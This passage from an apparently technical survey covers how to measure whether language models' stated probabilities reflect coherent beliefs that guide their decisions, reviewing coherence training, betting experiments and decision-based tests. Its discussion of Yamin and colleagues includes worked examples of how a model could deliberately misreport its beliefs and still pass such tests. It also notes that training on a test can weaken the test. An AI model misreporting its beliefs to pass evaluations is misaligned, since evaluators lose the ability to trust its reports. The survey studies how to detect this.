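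### Two authors with different styles

This kind of correction assumes that the model has coherent beliefs for the corrected probabilities to approach. Daniel Dragonevskiy's *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* describes a case where even a perfect text predictor gives incoherent answers. Two authors write equal amounts of text. The first always asserts a certain claim, and the second always denies it. The first writes 70% of their texts in a formal style and the second writes 30% of theirs that way, so the correlation between author and style is 0.4.

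Of every 100 formal texts, 70 come from the first author and assert the claim. A perfect predictor therefore gives the claim a probability of 0.7 after a formal prompt and 0.3 after an informal one. In general, for a correlation of ρ, the two probabilities are (1 + ρ)/2 and (1 − ρ)/2. A trader can buy a $1 bet on the claim for $0.30 in the informal style and sell the same bet for $0.70 in the formal one. The payouts cancel, so the trader keeps $0.40 whether or not the claim is true. This profit is 0.2 per unit staked, the measure Andrews and Sarkar used for stock forecasts.

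The predictor's answers are coherent within each style. It gives the claim 0.7 and its negation 0.3 in the formal style, and the reverse in the informal one. More data or a larger model wouldn't make the two styles agree, because the predictor already predicts the text perfectly. Training compares each prediction only with the text that follows, not with the predictor's answer to the same question in the other style.

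One objection is that the predictor has made no mistake, because style is evidence about the author. Dragonevskiy accepts this but replies that people who question a deployed model choose the style of their question freely, so the style is not evidence of whether the claim is true. The trader also profits regardless of the reason for the prices.

The reply justifies wanting the same answer in both styles. But the objection shows that each answer is an accurate probability that a text in that style will assert the claim, rather than a distorted report of a single belief about it. Similarly, a model's token probabilities for "green" and "yellow" reflect how people write about bananas. Training the predictor to answer 50% in both styles would make it coherent by teaching it to answer a different question.

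The theorem applies to pure text predictors. Developers train chatbots further, which may reduce the effect or add new ones.

### Training against a trader

Dragonevskiy tested the idea on small models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, reading their token probabilities for claims about invented objects and simple facts. Within a single question format, every model's median profit was below 0.05, the cutoff Dragonevskiy had set for abandoning the project.

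Profits were larger in a later analysis that compared a yes-or-no question in Russian with a true-or-false question in English about the same claim. The average profit per unit staked was 0.15 for the smallest version of Qwen2.5, 0.02 for the version with 3 billion parameters and 0.06 for the version with 7 billion. The largest version was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities. But its median profit across negations and paraphrases was between 0.43 and 0.48 for mountain heights and river lengths, close to the maximum of 0.5, so it must often have given contradictory answers with near certainty.

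Dragonevskiy then trained the smallest model on facts, with a penalty equal to the profit the best trader could make from its answers about a claim and its negation, or from its answers in the two formats. The median profit on negations fell to 0.003, compared with 0.331 for models trained on the facts alone. But two of the four runs collapsed. Some collapsed models answered 50% to everything, while others gave extreme answers that agreed with each other but were mostly unrelated to whether the claims were true.

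A second experiment also penalised the Brier score on claims whose truth was known. The results are averages over ten runs:

| Measure | Facts only | With trader and Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Median profit, negations | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Average profit, two formats | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 83% | 85% |

Eight of the ten runs were stable. The Brier penalty alone didn't reduce the profit between formats, so that reduction came from the trader. Training also had some effect on wordings not used in training. In a different model, Phi-3.5-mini, the median profit for a new Russian phrase meaning "it is false that" was 0.005 with the trader and 0.126 without it.

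At 7 billion parameters, even the untrained model looked almost perfectly coherent within each format, with a median profit of 0.0001. But its answers were extreme. For most kinds of question, at least 90% of them were below about 5% or above about 95%. A model that gives such answers can satisfy many checks without estimating its uncertainty sensibly. When Dragonevskiy trained this model against the trader, the profit on negations fell to zero, but in one of four runs the model's accuracy on facts fell to about 51%, which is close to guessing.

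This is a small study by one author, using questions built from templates, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to larger models or ordinary questions. Even one collapsed run, however, is enough to prove that training can produce coherent answers by destroying information. The successful runs kept their accuracy, but the Brier penalty relied on correct answers from outside the models, so they may have learned new probabilities instead of reporting old ones better.

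### Drift when a model repeats its answer

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, trained models for a different kind of coherence. They had a model answer the same multiple-choice question many times in one sequence, with its earlier answers included in the input. Because these answers add no new information about the question, the model's probability for each option may rise or fall after a particular answer, but the expected change should be zero. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a *martingale*.

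Llama-3.1-8B violated this requirement at first, with its average probabilities drifting over roughly the first five answers before settling. The drift was much smaller when the prompt already contained five "seed" answers, which Kim and colleagues sampled from the model with an ordinary prompt. They also trained models with a *self-consistency loss*, which moves earlier probabilities toward those given a few answers later while holding the later ones fixed. This greatly reduced the drift. With five seed answers, the trained Llama model was also better calibrated than the original model answering directly. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.107 to 0.067.

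Kim and colleagues suggest that the model has a coherent "true" belief state that it can't access immediately, but their accuracy figures are hard to reconcile with this. On CommonsenseQA, the model got 78% right when asked directly, but only 50% when they used its answers over a long unseeded sequence. Seeding the sequence with five samples of its direct answer brought accuracy back to 78%. If long sequences lead to the true belief, that belief is much less accurate than the model's first answer, unless the prompt contains samples of that answer to copy.

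Copying could also explain why the probabilities settle, and Kim and colleagues suggest feedback from earlier answers as a possible cause. Suppose a program starts with a list containing one A and one B. It picks a letter from the list at random, writes it as its answer and adds another copy of that letter to the list. Its probability of writing A changes after every answer, but the expected change is always zero, and the probability eventually settles. The program satisfies the martingale requirement exactly, yet it has no opinion about any question. Kim and colleagues note that the requirement is necessary but not sufficient for Bayesian inference, and that their method stabilises beliefs whether or not they are correct.

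### Coherence from training on outcomes

Training can also increase coherence when the reward doesn't measure it. Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 50,000 forecasting questions based on news articles and 2,000 from Metaculus. For the news questions, the model named an outcome and gave its probability. The reward combined a point for naming the right outcome with a version of the Brier score, and it didn't compare answers to related questions.

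On the consistency benchmark for events up to 2028, the trained model still did better than the original. The size of the gain is unclear, because violations fell by 44% on the betting measure and 19% on the frequentist one according to the main text, but by 15% and 4% according to the appendix. The appendix also shows that consistency on *Negation* got worse.

Reinforcement learning has an advantage over a promised payment for identifying beliefs because it doesn't depend on the model's goals. It makes high-scoring answers more likely, and under a proper scoring rule, those are answers that report the model's best estimate. However, it directly reinforces such reports only on questions like those in training, and it changes the estimates as well as the reports. Rewards based on proper scoring rules also have degenerate solutions. When Chandak and colleagues used the Brier score alone, the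 model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of cases. Adding the point for a right answer reduced this to about 4%.

### The case for training on consistency

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should optimise consistency directly. Ordinary training scores each answer separately, so it can miss faults that appear only when someone compares several answers. They propose adding a second term to the training objective:

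ordinary objective + λ × consistency of related answers

The number λ sets the weight on consistency. To reduce sycophancy, for example, a developer would reward a model for giving the same answer to two prompts that differ only in what the user seems to prefer. Factual consistency requires a model that learns a new fact to also change its answers to the questions that the fact affects. Pres and colleagues argue that judging whether two answers agree is often easier than writing the right answer, so language models could provide much of the supervision.

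They recognise that a model could become consistent by giving cautious, unhelpful answers, so they keep the ordinary objective. They also cite Africa and Mani's finding that consistency training can amplify sycophancy. This could happen because a model that gives a bill a 50% chance of passing when the user has no opinion, and 75% when the user expects it to pass, would be as consistent answering 75% both times as answering 50% both times. And where the user's opinion is good evidence, rewarding the model for giving the same answer both times would train it to ignore that evidence.

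Consistency training is well justified when it is clear how a model's answers should relate to each other and a separate objective keeps them informative. Users benefit from probabilities that don't depend on a question's wording, even if training introduced those probabilities. But such probabilities may not help an evaluator who wants to know what the model believed before training.

### Coherence tests after coherence training

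Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained on consistency could learn to score well without forecasting better. Such training can also make passing a coherence test weaker evidence that a model's answers all report one set of beliefs. Suppose an evaluator is 50% confident that they do. If they do, the model has a 90% chance of passing, and if they don't, it has a 10% chance. Passing then raises the evaluator's confidence to 90%. After training on the test, the chances of passing might rise to 99% and 90%, respectively. Passing would then raise the evaluator's confidence only to about 52%.

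Tests that differ from the training remain more informative. An evaluator who checked only negations would have considered correction with *Negation* a success, but *Cond* revealed the damage. Paleka and colleagues suggest having an adversary write checks that it expects the model to fail. If developers add those checks to the training, the evaluator will need new ones.

Comparing several training runs would test more directly whether training uncovers a belief the model already had. A developer could train copies of the same model for coherence, with different random seeds and without supplying any correct answers, then ask them questions on which the original model gave conflicting probabilities. If training does uncover an existing belief, the copies should give similar probabilities. If they become equally coherent but give different probabilities, training has created at least some of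 the answers. Agreement would be weaker evidence than disagreement, because a bias shared by all the copies could also produce it.

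## Comparing stated probabilities with the model's decisions

Training can make a model's stated probabilities agree with each other without connecting them to anything else the model does. A belief, in the sense used here, also helps produce choices, so an evaluator can compare what a model states with what it decides. Suppose a model gives a patient a 10% chance of heart disease and, in a fresh session, recommends treating the patient for it. The 10% may misreport the model's belief, or the model may believe 10% and recommend treatment because leaving the disease untreated would be much worse than treating a healthy person. An evaluator can't distinguish these explanations from choices alone, because a decision depends on both how likely each outcome is and how much it matters.

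### Probability multiplied by value

In the standard theory of rational choice, an agent multiplies the value of an action in each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome, adds up the results, and takes the action with the highest total. Beliefs affect the total only as multipliers of values. Baccelli (2017), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, illustrates the consequences with Mr Smith, a surgeon whose wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. He thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, but money would be worth twice as much to him if she lived as if she died. To him, a bet that pays $*x* if she lives and $*y* if she dies is worth

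½ × *x* + ½ × ½*y* = *x*/2 + *y*/4

Now take someone who values money equally in both outcomes and believes that Mrs Smith has a 2/3 chance of surviving. To this person, the bet is worth

⅔ × *x* + ⅓ × *y*

This is 4/3 of Mr Smith's figure for any *x* and *y*. The two people therefore rank all bets in the same order, and we cannot tell them apart by their choices between bets.

The same method can make the choices fit any belief that gives every outcome some probability. If we multiply the belief in each outcome by a positive number, which can differ between outcomes, rescale the results to sum to 1, and divide the value of everything in each outcome by that outcome's number, all the choices stay the same. This is the same reweighting as in Case 3, except that it comes from the values, and coherence tests can't detect it either. For example, Mr Smith's bets are coherent, but they imply a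 belief of 2/3 that he doesn't hold.

Economists call this the problem of *state-dependent utility*. Savage's theory, which derives probabilities from choices, would assign Mr Smith a probability of 2/3 because it adopts the convention that money has the same value in every outcome. *The shape of incomplete preferences* calls that convention arbitrary and untestable, since differences in the scale of values would have "exactly the same effects as beliefs". In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler let values depend on events and find that the probabilities are then no longer unique, so they need a further reason to select one set. According to *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022), Savage admitted that the problem was serious but accepted it for lack of a better theory.

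Paying for accurate probabilities doesn't solve the problem. Under the payment scheme described in the first section, Mr Smith would do best by announcing a 2/3 chance that his wife will live. Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, points out that almost all such schemes have this flaw, because each amounts to a choice from a menu of bets.

An evaluator can detect some differences in value by varying the prize. In another version of Baccelli's story, Mr Smith would become more cautious if his wife died, so $*x* would be worth only √*x* to him. He can bet on her death, or on an event that has a 10% chance and can happen only if she lives. For a prize of $100 he chooses the 10% event, because 0.1 × 100 is more than 0.5 × √100. For a prize of $9 he bets on her death, because 0.5 × √9 is more than 0.1 × 9. But if her death simply halved the value of money, he would make the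 same choice whatever the prize, so the evaluator could not detect the difference this way.

Tsakas argues that the problem matters even though either explanation predicts the same choices, because people often want to know a belief for purposes other than predicting choices. An investor may ask a property expert about future prices to guide her own investments, whatever the expert plans to buy. Someone who asks a language model for a probability usually wants it for their own decisions too.

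### A question about something with no stakes

Tsakas solves this by asking about a second event, a *proxy*, that the person doesn't care about once they know the main outcome. In his example, a woman's paralysed husband, who may recover, is in a trial that gives him a new drug or a placebo with equal chances. She would value money more if he recovered. But once she knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which treatment he received. Her bets about the treatment, made separately for each outcome, therefore reveal her conditional probabilities without distortion.

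To add some numbers, suppose these bets show that she would put the chance of the placebo at 25% if he recovers and 56.25% if he doesn't. Her overall chance of the placebo is 50%, so her chance of recovery, *r*, must satisfy

0.25*r* + 0.5625(1 − *r*) = 0.5

which gives *r* = 0.2. Her chance of recovery given the placebo is then 0.25 × 0.2/0.5 = 10%. The placebo has no effect, so this is also her belief about recovery without the trial.

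The proxy can also be the reliability of some evidence. The woman might hear that a doctor has predicted recovery, but that there is a 50% chance the doctor is a charlatan. An evaluator could similarly ask a language model how likely it is that a reassuring report came from an unreliable source if the patient turns out to be ill. The method assumes that the person has no stake in the proxy and updates by Bayes' rule, though Tsakas describes how to adjust it for people who update differently. The person's choices can't verify that they have no stake in the proxy, but this is easier to defend than assuming equal values in every outcome, because the evaluator chooses the proxy to fit the case. With a model, the evaluator would also have to assume that its answers to the conditional questions are undistorted.

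Tsakas's 2021 paper offers a simpler test that shows only the direction of a misreport. After someone reports a candidate's chance of winning, the experimenter lets them choose between two coin tosses. In the first, they either receive a prize and the candidate's campaign receives a donation, or neither happens. In the second, exactly one of the two happens. Someone who would enjoy the prize more if the candidate won prefers the first toss, and the same preference will have led them to overstate the candidate's chances.

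### Testing a stated probability without knowing the values

These methods rely on people wanting a prize, but it isn't clear what a language model values, if anything. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, therefore make no assumption about which outcomes a model prefers. They provisionally treat the model's stated probability as its belief, then test whether any fixed set of values could explain its decisions.

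The researchers describe a case to the model, and the model states a probability, *p*. In a separate session, they give it the same description and it chooses an action, *A*. The researchers also know the true outcome, θ, which is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not.

The agent in their theory is only *near-rational*. It gives each action a value in each outcome and chooses the probabilities *q* of its actions to maximise

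(expected value of the actions under *q*) − *C*(*q*)

where *C* is a penalty that can make it spread its choices over several actions. Different penalties describe agents whose tastes vary randomly, agents that guard against being wrong about their own values, and agents that are reluctant to depart from a default habit. If no agent of this kind could hold the stated probabilities and make the observed choices, the stated probabilities can't be the beliefs behind the decisions, at least if the model is near-rational at all.

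### Sufficiency: decisions should add no information

If a stated probability is the belief behind a decision, it should contain everything about the outcome that the model used in deciding. Among patients with the same stated probability, the model's actions can then differ only by chance, so they shouldn't help an evaluator tell who is ill. In symbols, for every action *a*,

Pr(*A* = *a* | *p*, θ = 1) = Pr(*A* = *a* | *p*, θ = 0)

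The proof is that a near-rational agent's choice probabilities depend on the case description only through its belief. For a given belief, those probabilities are therefore the same whether or not the patient is ill.

Suppose a model states 30% for each of 100 patients and then makes these decisions:

| Decision | Ill | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses the disease | 24 | 16 |
| Doesn't diagnose it | 6 | 54 |

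Thirty of the patients were ill, so the stated probability was perfectly calibrated. But the model diagnosed the disease in 80% of the ill patients and only 23% of the healthy ones. Of the patients it diagnosed, 60% were ill, compared with 10% of the others. Something in the descriptions that helps distinguish ill patients from healthy ones therefore affected the model's decisions but not its stated probability.

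### Steadiness: choices should follow the stated probability

A model that wrote random probabilities and took random actions would pass the sufficiency test, because its actions would carry no information about anything. Yamin and colleagues therefore also require the model's choices to move steadily toward actions better suited to illness as the stated probability of illness rises.

The share of each separate action needn't rise or fall steadily. Suppose the model can also defer, which means declining to diagnose:

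| Stated probability | No disease | Defer | Disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| 50% | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| 90% | 5% | 10% | 85% |

Deferral rises and then falls, which makes sense for a cautious doctor. To handle such cases, write *d*ₐ for how much more valuable action *a* is if the patient is ill than if the patient is healthy. Write *q*ₐ(*p*) for the share of cases with stated probability *p* in which the model takes that action. Steadiness requires that for any two stated probabilities *p* < *p*′,

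Σ *q*ₐ(*p*) *d*ₐ ≤ Σ *q*ₐ(*p*′) *d*ₐ

where each sum covers all the actions. If *d* is 0 for "no disease", 0.5 for deferring and 1 for "disease", the sums in the table are 0.05, 0.45 and 0.90, so the choices are steady.

The evaluator doesn't know the values of *d*, so they use a linear program to find the values that make the smallest rise between neighbouring groups as large as possible. If the result is positive, the choices are strictly steady for some values of *d*. If it is zero, some values keep the choices from falling, but none make them rise between every pair of neighbouring groups. If it is negative, no values make the choices steady. This test needs only stated probabilities and actions, so an evaluator could apply it to forecasts whose outcomes aren't yet known, whereas the sufficiency test requires the true outcomes.

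### What passing both tests means

If a near-rational agent holds the stated beliefs, the data must satisfy sufficiency and steadiness. In their Proposition 5, Yamin and colleagues prove the converse, using the weak form of steadiness and a slightly wider class of penalties. If the data satisfy both conditions, some near-rational agent that believes the stated probabilities would produce the same pattern of stated probabilities, actions and outcomes.

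The proof constructs such an agent, which believes whatever probability the model states and takes each action as often as the model does at that probability. Steadiness guarantees that these frequencies are optimal for some set of values and some penalty. Sufficiency guarantees that the agent's actions match the outcomes as well as the model's did, even though the agent knows only the stated probability. As with the representation theorems discussed earlier, no stricter test of the same data could be valid without further assumptions.

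But the agent in the proof need not resemble the model. Suppose a model states half of whatever probability it believes, such as 20% when it believes 40%, but bases its decisions on its actual beliefs. It still states the same probability for patients about whom it has the same belief, so the sufficiency test gives the same result as it would for an honest model. Higher beliefs also produce higher reports, so the choices remain steady. The model therefore passes both tests, as it would with any other strictly increasing distortion, including the straight line of Case 1.

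A model could even report the reverse of what it believes, stating 90% when it believes 10%. It would then diagnose disease less often as its stated probability rose, but the linear program could still fit these decisions by giving the model a preference for wrong diagnoses. An evaluator can rule that out by assuming that the model prefers correct diagnoses, but the scale of its beliefs would still be unknown because of Mr Smith's problem. If a model triples the odds in its reports, stating 50% when it believes 25%, its choices between treating and not treating can look like those of an honest model that gives a third as much weight to missed disease. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently sophisticated model could deliberately misreport its beliefs and pass the test.

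They also require that an action's value depend only on the action and the outcome, not on the case description. Without this restriction, one could explain any behaviour by supposing that the model values doing exactly what it does in each case, much as Armstrong and Mindermann's trivial planner fits any behaviour.

Under this restriction, a model can fail the sufficiency test even if it states its beliefs sincerely. Suppose a model sincerely states a 30% probability of disease for both older and younger patients, when 40% of the older ones and 20% of the younger ones are ill. It diagnoses the disease more readily in the older patients only because it considers missed disease worse at their age. Its decisions then help predict who is ill, so it fails the test. Yamin and colleagues accept this because no observation could distinguish such a model from one that believes older patients are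 at greater risk. They settle the ambiguity between belief and value by convention, classifying as belief whatever part of decision-making carries information about the outcome.

### Four medical tasks

Yamin and colleagues applied the tests to four diagnoses. The heart disease cases came from hospital records, the diabetes cases from a US health survey, and the cases of fever and colic in children from probability models built by a paediatric expert. They sampled 200 cases for each diagnosis and ran each case five times with each of four model settings: GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, GPT-5 with high reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. These models date from 2025 and newer ones have overtaken them, so the results may not hold for current systems.

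All 16 combinations of task and model failed the strict sufficiency test. To measure how badly, Yamin and colleagues trained one statistical model to predict the outcome from the stated probability and another to predict it from the stated probability and the decision. The table shows how much adding the decision reduced the mean squared error on new cases. In the earlier example of 100 patients, the error would fall from 0.21 to 0.15, a reduction of 29%.

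| Task | GPT-5, minimal | GPT-5, high | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 18.4% | 9.9% | 22.4% | 14.6% |
| Colic | 6.3% | 6.9% | −3.5% | 11.1% |
| Fever | −0.1% | 1.9% | 1.5% | 5.0% |
| Diabetes | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% | about 30% |

The improvement was clearly above zero in only eight of the 16 combinations. Yamin and colleagues conclude that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models. This is fair on average, since the figure for GPT-5 with high reasoning is 4.9%, but less fair for heart disease, where every model's figure was at least 9.9%.

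Noise in the stated probabilities could explain part of the failure. Suppose a model believes 20% about one patient and 40% about another, but random variation makes it write 30% for both. Its decisions, made in separate sessions, will still reflect the difference and help predict who is ill. Repeated answers to the same prompt had a standard deviation of about ten percentage points, so such cases must have been common. Repeating the test with the average of each patient's five stated probabilities would show how much of the failure remains.

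Each patient also appears five times with the same outcome, and often with the same decision, which can make decisions look more informative than they are. Yamin and colleagues kept each patient's repetitions together when they measured the size of the effect, but they don't describe doing this for the strict test. The table is therefore better evidence than the 16 failures out of 16.

Miscalibration is a less likely explanation. Yamin and colleagues recalibrated the stated probabilities, but all 16 combinations still failed, which they take as evidence of a deeper mismatch. Recalibration could hardly have helped, though, because their method never reverses the order of two probabilities. It therefore either leaves each group of patients who share a stated probability intact or merges it with neighbouring groups. Merging discards information, which may be why the measured violation grew in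 15 of the 16 combinations.

The models did better on steadiness. Nine combinations were strictly steady, six were consistent with weak steadiness, and one, Llama on fever, violated even the weak form. No model was strictly steady on diabetes. If a model makes nearly the same decision for every patient, its decisions can't add information or respond to the stated probability. This may be why two of the diabetes results in the table are almost zero. If so, those results are little evidence that the stated probabilities are good reports.

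The "decisions" were also close to being stated probabilities. In response to the prompt, the model said whether it could decide if the patient was likely to have the condition, and which answer it would give if it had to choose. It prescribed no treatment and had no consequences to weigh. A bias that affects everything the model writes about a disease could therefore have distorted its stated probabilities and its decisions in the same way. Decisions made during a longer task, such as which tests to order, would be more independent evidence of the model's belief.

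Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the stated probabilities changed when they told the models that answers would be scored by squared error. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, the change was about as large as the variation between repeated answers. For Llama it was more than twice as large, with a typical difference of 22 percentage points. A belief about a patient shouldn't depend on how the answer is scored, so if Llama has a stable belief, at least one of its two sets of answers misreports it.

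### Averaging over possible findings

Another check in the same study compares stated probabilities only with each other. Suppose a patient hasn't yet had a heart tracing. The model gives a 40% chance that the tracing will be abnormal, and a chance of heart disease of 50% if it is abnormal and 10% if it is normal. Its current probability of heart disease should then be

0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 26%

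This rule is the *law of iterated expectation*. The *ExpEvidence* check in the forecasting benchmark applies it to an event that either happens or doesn't, and Yamin and colleagues extend it to findings with more than two possible values.

They measured the gap between the model's direct answer and the weighted average as a fraction of the direct answer. As a baseline, they used statistical models trained on the correct probabilities. The language models' gaps were typically much larger than the baseline's, and no language model was consistently best. Models that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily have small gaps.

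The two kinds of test can give different results because the decision tests don't compare the probabilities a model gives before and after a finding. Suppose the model states 35% instead of 26% before the tracing. It might defer at 35%, diagnose heart disease at 50% and rule it out at 10%. Each decision fits the probability stated at the time, so the model could pass both decision tests even though its probabilities don't average correctly.

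Such a model might have incoherent beliefs and report them accurately. It might also have coherent beliefs but report them with an increasing distortion that makes the reports incoherent, which the decision tests can't detect. This matters for the methods in earlier sections because correcting the answers to make them coherent could recover the beliefs if the reports are distorted, but would replace accurate reports with probabilities the model doesn't hold if the beliefs themselves are incoherent.

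### Bets against the stated probability

An evaluator could identify the scale of a model's beliefs by specifying how good or bad each outcome is. If a missed disease is four times as bad as a needless treatment, and the model accepts that ratio, it should start treating when its belief that the patient has the disease passes 20%. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) used this approach with bets on public events in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for the probabilities of 366 events from Metaculus. They then gave each model Metaculus's probability as a market price and told it to bet so as to maximise either its expected wealth or the expected logarithm of its wealth. Under either goal, the model should bet on the event if its own probability is above the price and against it if below.

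Every model took the side favoured by its stated probability at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet against their stated probabilities more often than with them. When the event was a fair coin landing heads and the price was 25% or 75%, every model except Gemma 2 9B always chose the right side, so inability to bet doesn't explain the mismatch. The bets under the two goals also largely agreed. Pal and colleagues conclude that the models act consistently, but not in line with their beliefs.

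The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because the models may have formed new beliefs before betting. The betting prompt included the market price and an instruction to make its own estimate. A price based on at least 100 forecasters is good evidence, so a sensible model would move its estimate toward the price. That alone shouldn't move the estimate past the price, but it brings the two closer, so random variation is more likely to put the estimate on the other side.

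The sample prompt that Pal and colleagues print may also have influenced the bets. Its only worked example has a probability ten points above the market price and a bet on "yes". A model that imitated the example would often bet on "yes" whatever it had said earlier. If the prompts for both goals contained such an example, the model's bets would then agree with each other. The coin test wouldn't have revealed this because its prompt had an example for each side. Comparing each bet with the estimate the model made while betting would show whether the model bet against its current estimate or had changed its earlier one.

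Pal and colleagues suggest asking a model to state its belief before it acts. This would probably make the model's decisions match its stated probabilities more closely, but the match would be weaker evidence of what the model believes, because the model could choose its action to fit the number it has just written. The same problem can arise when a model answers fourteen related questions in one prompt.

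In another experiment, models decided whether to keep an answer after a user challenged it. A model should keep its answers more often when it is more confident in them, which is a version of the steadiness test. Pal and colleagues scored this from −1 to 1, where 1 means the rate of keeping answers always rises with confidence. Over four sets of questions, GPT-4o averaged 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.44.

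For Llama 3.1 8B, the result depended on the measure of confidence. On short factual questions, its score was −0.89 when confidence came from the token probabilities of "true" and "false", but 0.64 when it came from how often 100 sampled answers agreed. So the same decisions look almost perfectly perverse by the first measure and fairly sensible by the second. The sampled answers predict Llama's behaviour better here, which is some reason to prefer them as a measure of its belief. But a model that tends to repeat an answer across samples may also tend to repeat it when challenged, whether or not it believes the answer.

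## Inferring one hidden belief from many kinds of answer

Llama's decisions looked perverse under one measure of confidence and sensible under another, so it is risky to treat any single measure as the model's belief. Smolin and Wilder instead treat each of a model's answers about a case as imperfect evidence of one hidden belief, then test how well that belief predicts answers they held back. If no single number predicts the answers, there is little point in saying that the model has a belief about the case.

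Their method has the same structure as the statistics behind large exams, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) review in *Item Response Theory*. Each pupil has a hidden ability, and each question has a curve showing how likely a pupil of a given ability is to answer it correctly. Here the case corresponds to the pupil, the model's belief about the case to the pupil's ability, and the prompt to the exam question.

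### Sixteen questions about one patient

One of the cases is a 70-year-old man from a US health survey. He is of normal weight, doesn't smoke, and reports no diabetes, high blood pressure or cardiovascular disease. The model answers 16 questions about whether he has chronic kidney disease:

- One asks for the probability as a number.
- One offers five verbal options from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and another offers five ranges of probability.
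- One asks whether to screen him, without giving a standard.
- Four say to screen him if the probability is at least 5%, 10%, 20% or 33.3%.
- Four say that missing the disease is 19, 9, 4 or 2 times as costly as screening a healthy person.
- Four offer a bet that wins 19, 9, 4 or 2 points if he has the disease and loses one point if he doesn't.

The last twelve questions form four matched sets of three. A bet that wins 4 points or loses 1 breaks even at a probability of 20%, because 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. As in the earlier treatment example, 20% is also the threshold for treating when missing the disease is 4 times as bad as treating a healthy patient. A model that follows the instructions should therefore give the same answer to all three questions in a set.

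### From the hidden belief to the answers

Write *z* for the hidden belief about a case, a number between 0 and 1. The statistical model assumes that the numerical answer varies randomly around *z* and equals *z* on average. For decision *j*, it assumes that

log-odds of taking the action = *c*ⱼ + *k*ⱼ × log-odds of *z*

where *k*ⱼ is positive. This gives an S-shaped curve. The chance of screening the patient rises with *z* and passes 50% where the log-odds of *z* equal −*c*ⱼ/*k*ⱼ. If *k*ⱼ is large, the curve is steep and the model acts almost as if it had a fixed cutoff. The two multiple-choice questions have similar rising curves.

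The curves have to rise because otherwise a single number could encode any set of answers. The digits of 0.0110100…, for example, could record thirteen yes-or-no answers, one per digit. That number would predict every answer perfectly but have nothing to do with how likely the disease is. Smolin and Wilder take the requirement from the steadiness condition of Yamin and colleagues. They also assume that answers about the same case are independent once *z* is fixed, so the answers can be related only through *z*.

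For example, suppose *z* can only be 5%, 15% or 30%, and that each is equally likely at first. The table shows the chance of each of three answers, based on invented curves.

| Hidden belief | Writes "15%" | Doesn't screen at a 20% threshold | Accepts the 9-point bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0% | 96% | 18% |
| 15% | 4.9% | 67% | 72% |
| 30% | 1.5% | 25% | 94% |

The model writes "15%" and decides not to screen him at the 20% threshold. The evaluator multiplies the chances of these two answers in each row and rescales the results to sum to 1, which gives the three beliefs probabilities of 21%, 71% and 8%. Averaging the last column with these weights gives a 62% chance that the model will accept the bet, which breaks even at 10%. If the model had decided to screen him, the predicted chance would have been 80%.

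In the study, *z* can take any value. Smolin and Wilder fitted the curves and the overall distribution of beliefs to about 320 cases, used about 80 more to decide when to stop fitting, and tested the predictions on the remaining 100.

### How well one number predicts the answers

Smolin and Wilder collected answers from nine models, ranging from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three domains. The first was screening for kidney disease. The second was Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf. Given part of a game, the model judged whether a particular player was a werewolf. The third was forecasting social science experiments, where the model judged which of two conditions would produce the higher average response.

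In the main test, the researchers predicted all 13 decisions from the three probability answers, and then did the reverse. They measured *concordance*, which is how often the prediction correctly ranks two cases that received different answers. Guessing would score 0.5. Highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60% to 90% of the variation in their answers. Less capable models scored much lower. Adding a second hidden number for each case, or allowing more flexible curves, did not detectably improve the predictions.

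The results are strong, but the questions are less varied than they look. Every prompt told the model to reason before answering. A model told to screen at 20% can therefore write an estimate in its reasoning and compare it with 20%. Its decision is then a stated probability in another form. Twelve of the 13 decisions come with a threshold or equivalent stakes. In the other, the model has to supply its own standard, so its choices are better evidence that beliefs guide decisions. On that decision, the strong models came closer to acting on a fixed cutoff in *z*, while the weaker models' choices rose with *z* only weakly and noisily.

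Smolin and Wilder also tested whether the predictions transfer to instructions and domains outside the data used for fitting. For a decision with threshold *t*, they used one formula for all three ways of presenting it:

log-odds of acting = *c* + *k* × (log-odds of *z* − log-odds of *t*)

They fitted *c* and *k* to two presentations, two domains, or both at once, and predicted the third in each case. For the most capable models, concordance was close to 1 and the predictions explained about 60% to 80% of the variation. Transfer between domains is more impressive because a formula fitted to decisions in Werewolf and survey experiments predicted decisions about kidney patients. Transfer between presentations is easier because each withheld decision had equivalents among those used to infer *z*. Inferring *z* from the probability answers alone gave similar results, except that the predictions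 explained less of the variation when Werewolf was the new domain.

An evaluator may not need all 16 answers. For the best models, the numerical probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other available answers, measured by how far concordance exceeds 0.5. For example, if the full set scored 0.90 and the number alone scored 0.87, the share would be 0.37/0.40, or 92.5%. The share was much lower for weak models.

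Yamin and colleagues had found that decisions often carried information about the outcome that the stated probability lacked. Smolin and Wilder repeated the check with the inferred belief. For highly capable models, the average violation was below 5% on their scale. Their test is lenient because the inferred belief draws on all 16 answers, including the decision under test.

### Different wordings of the same decision

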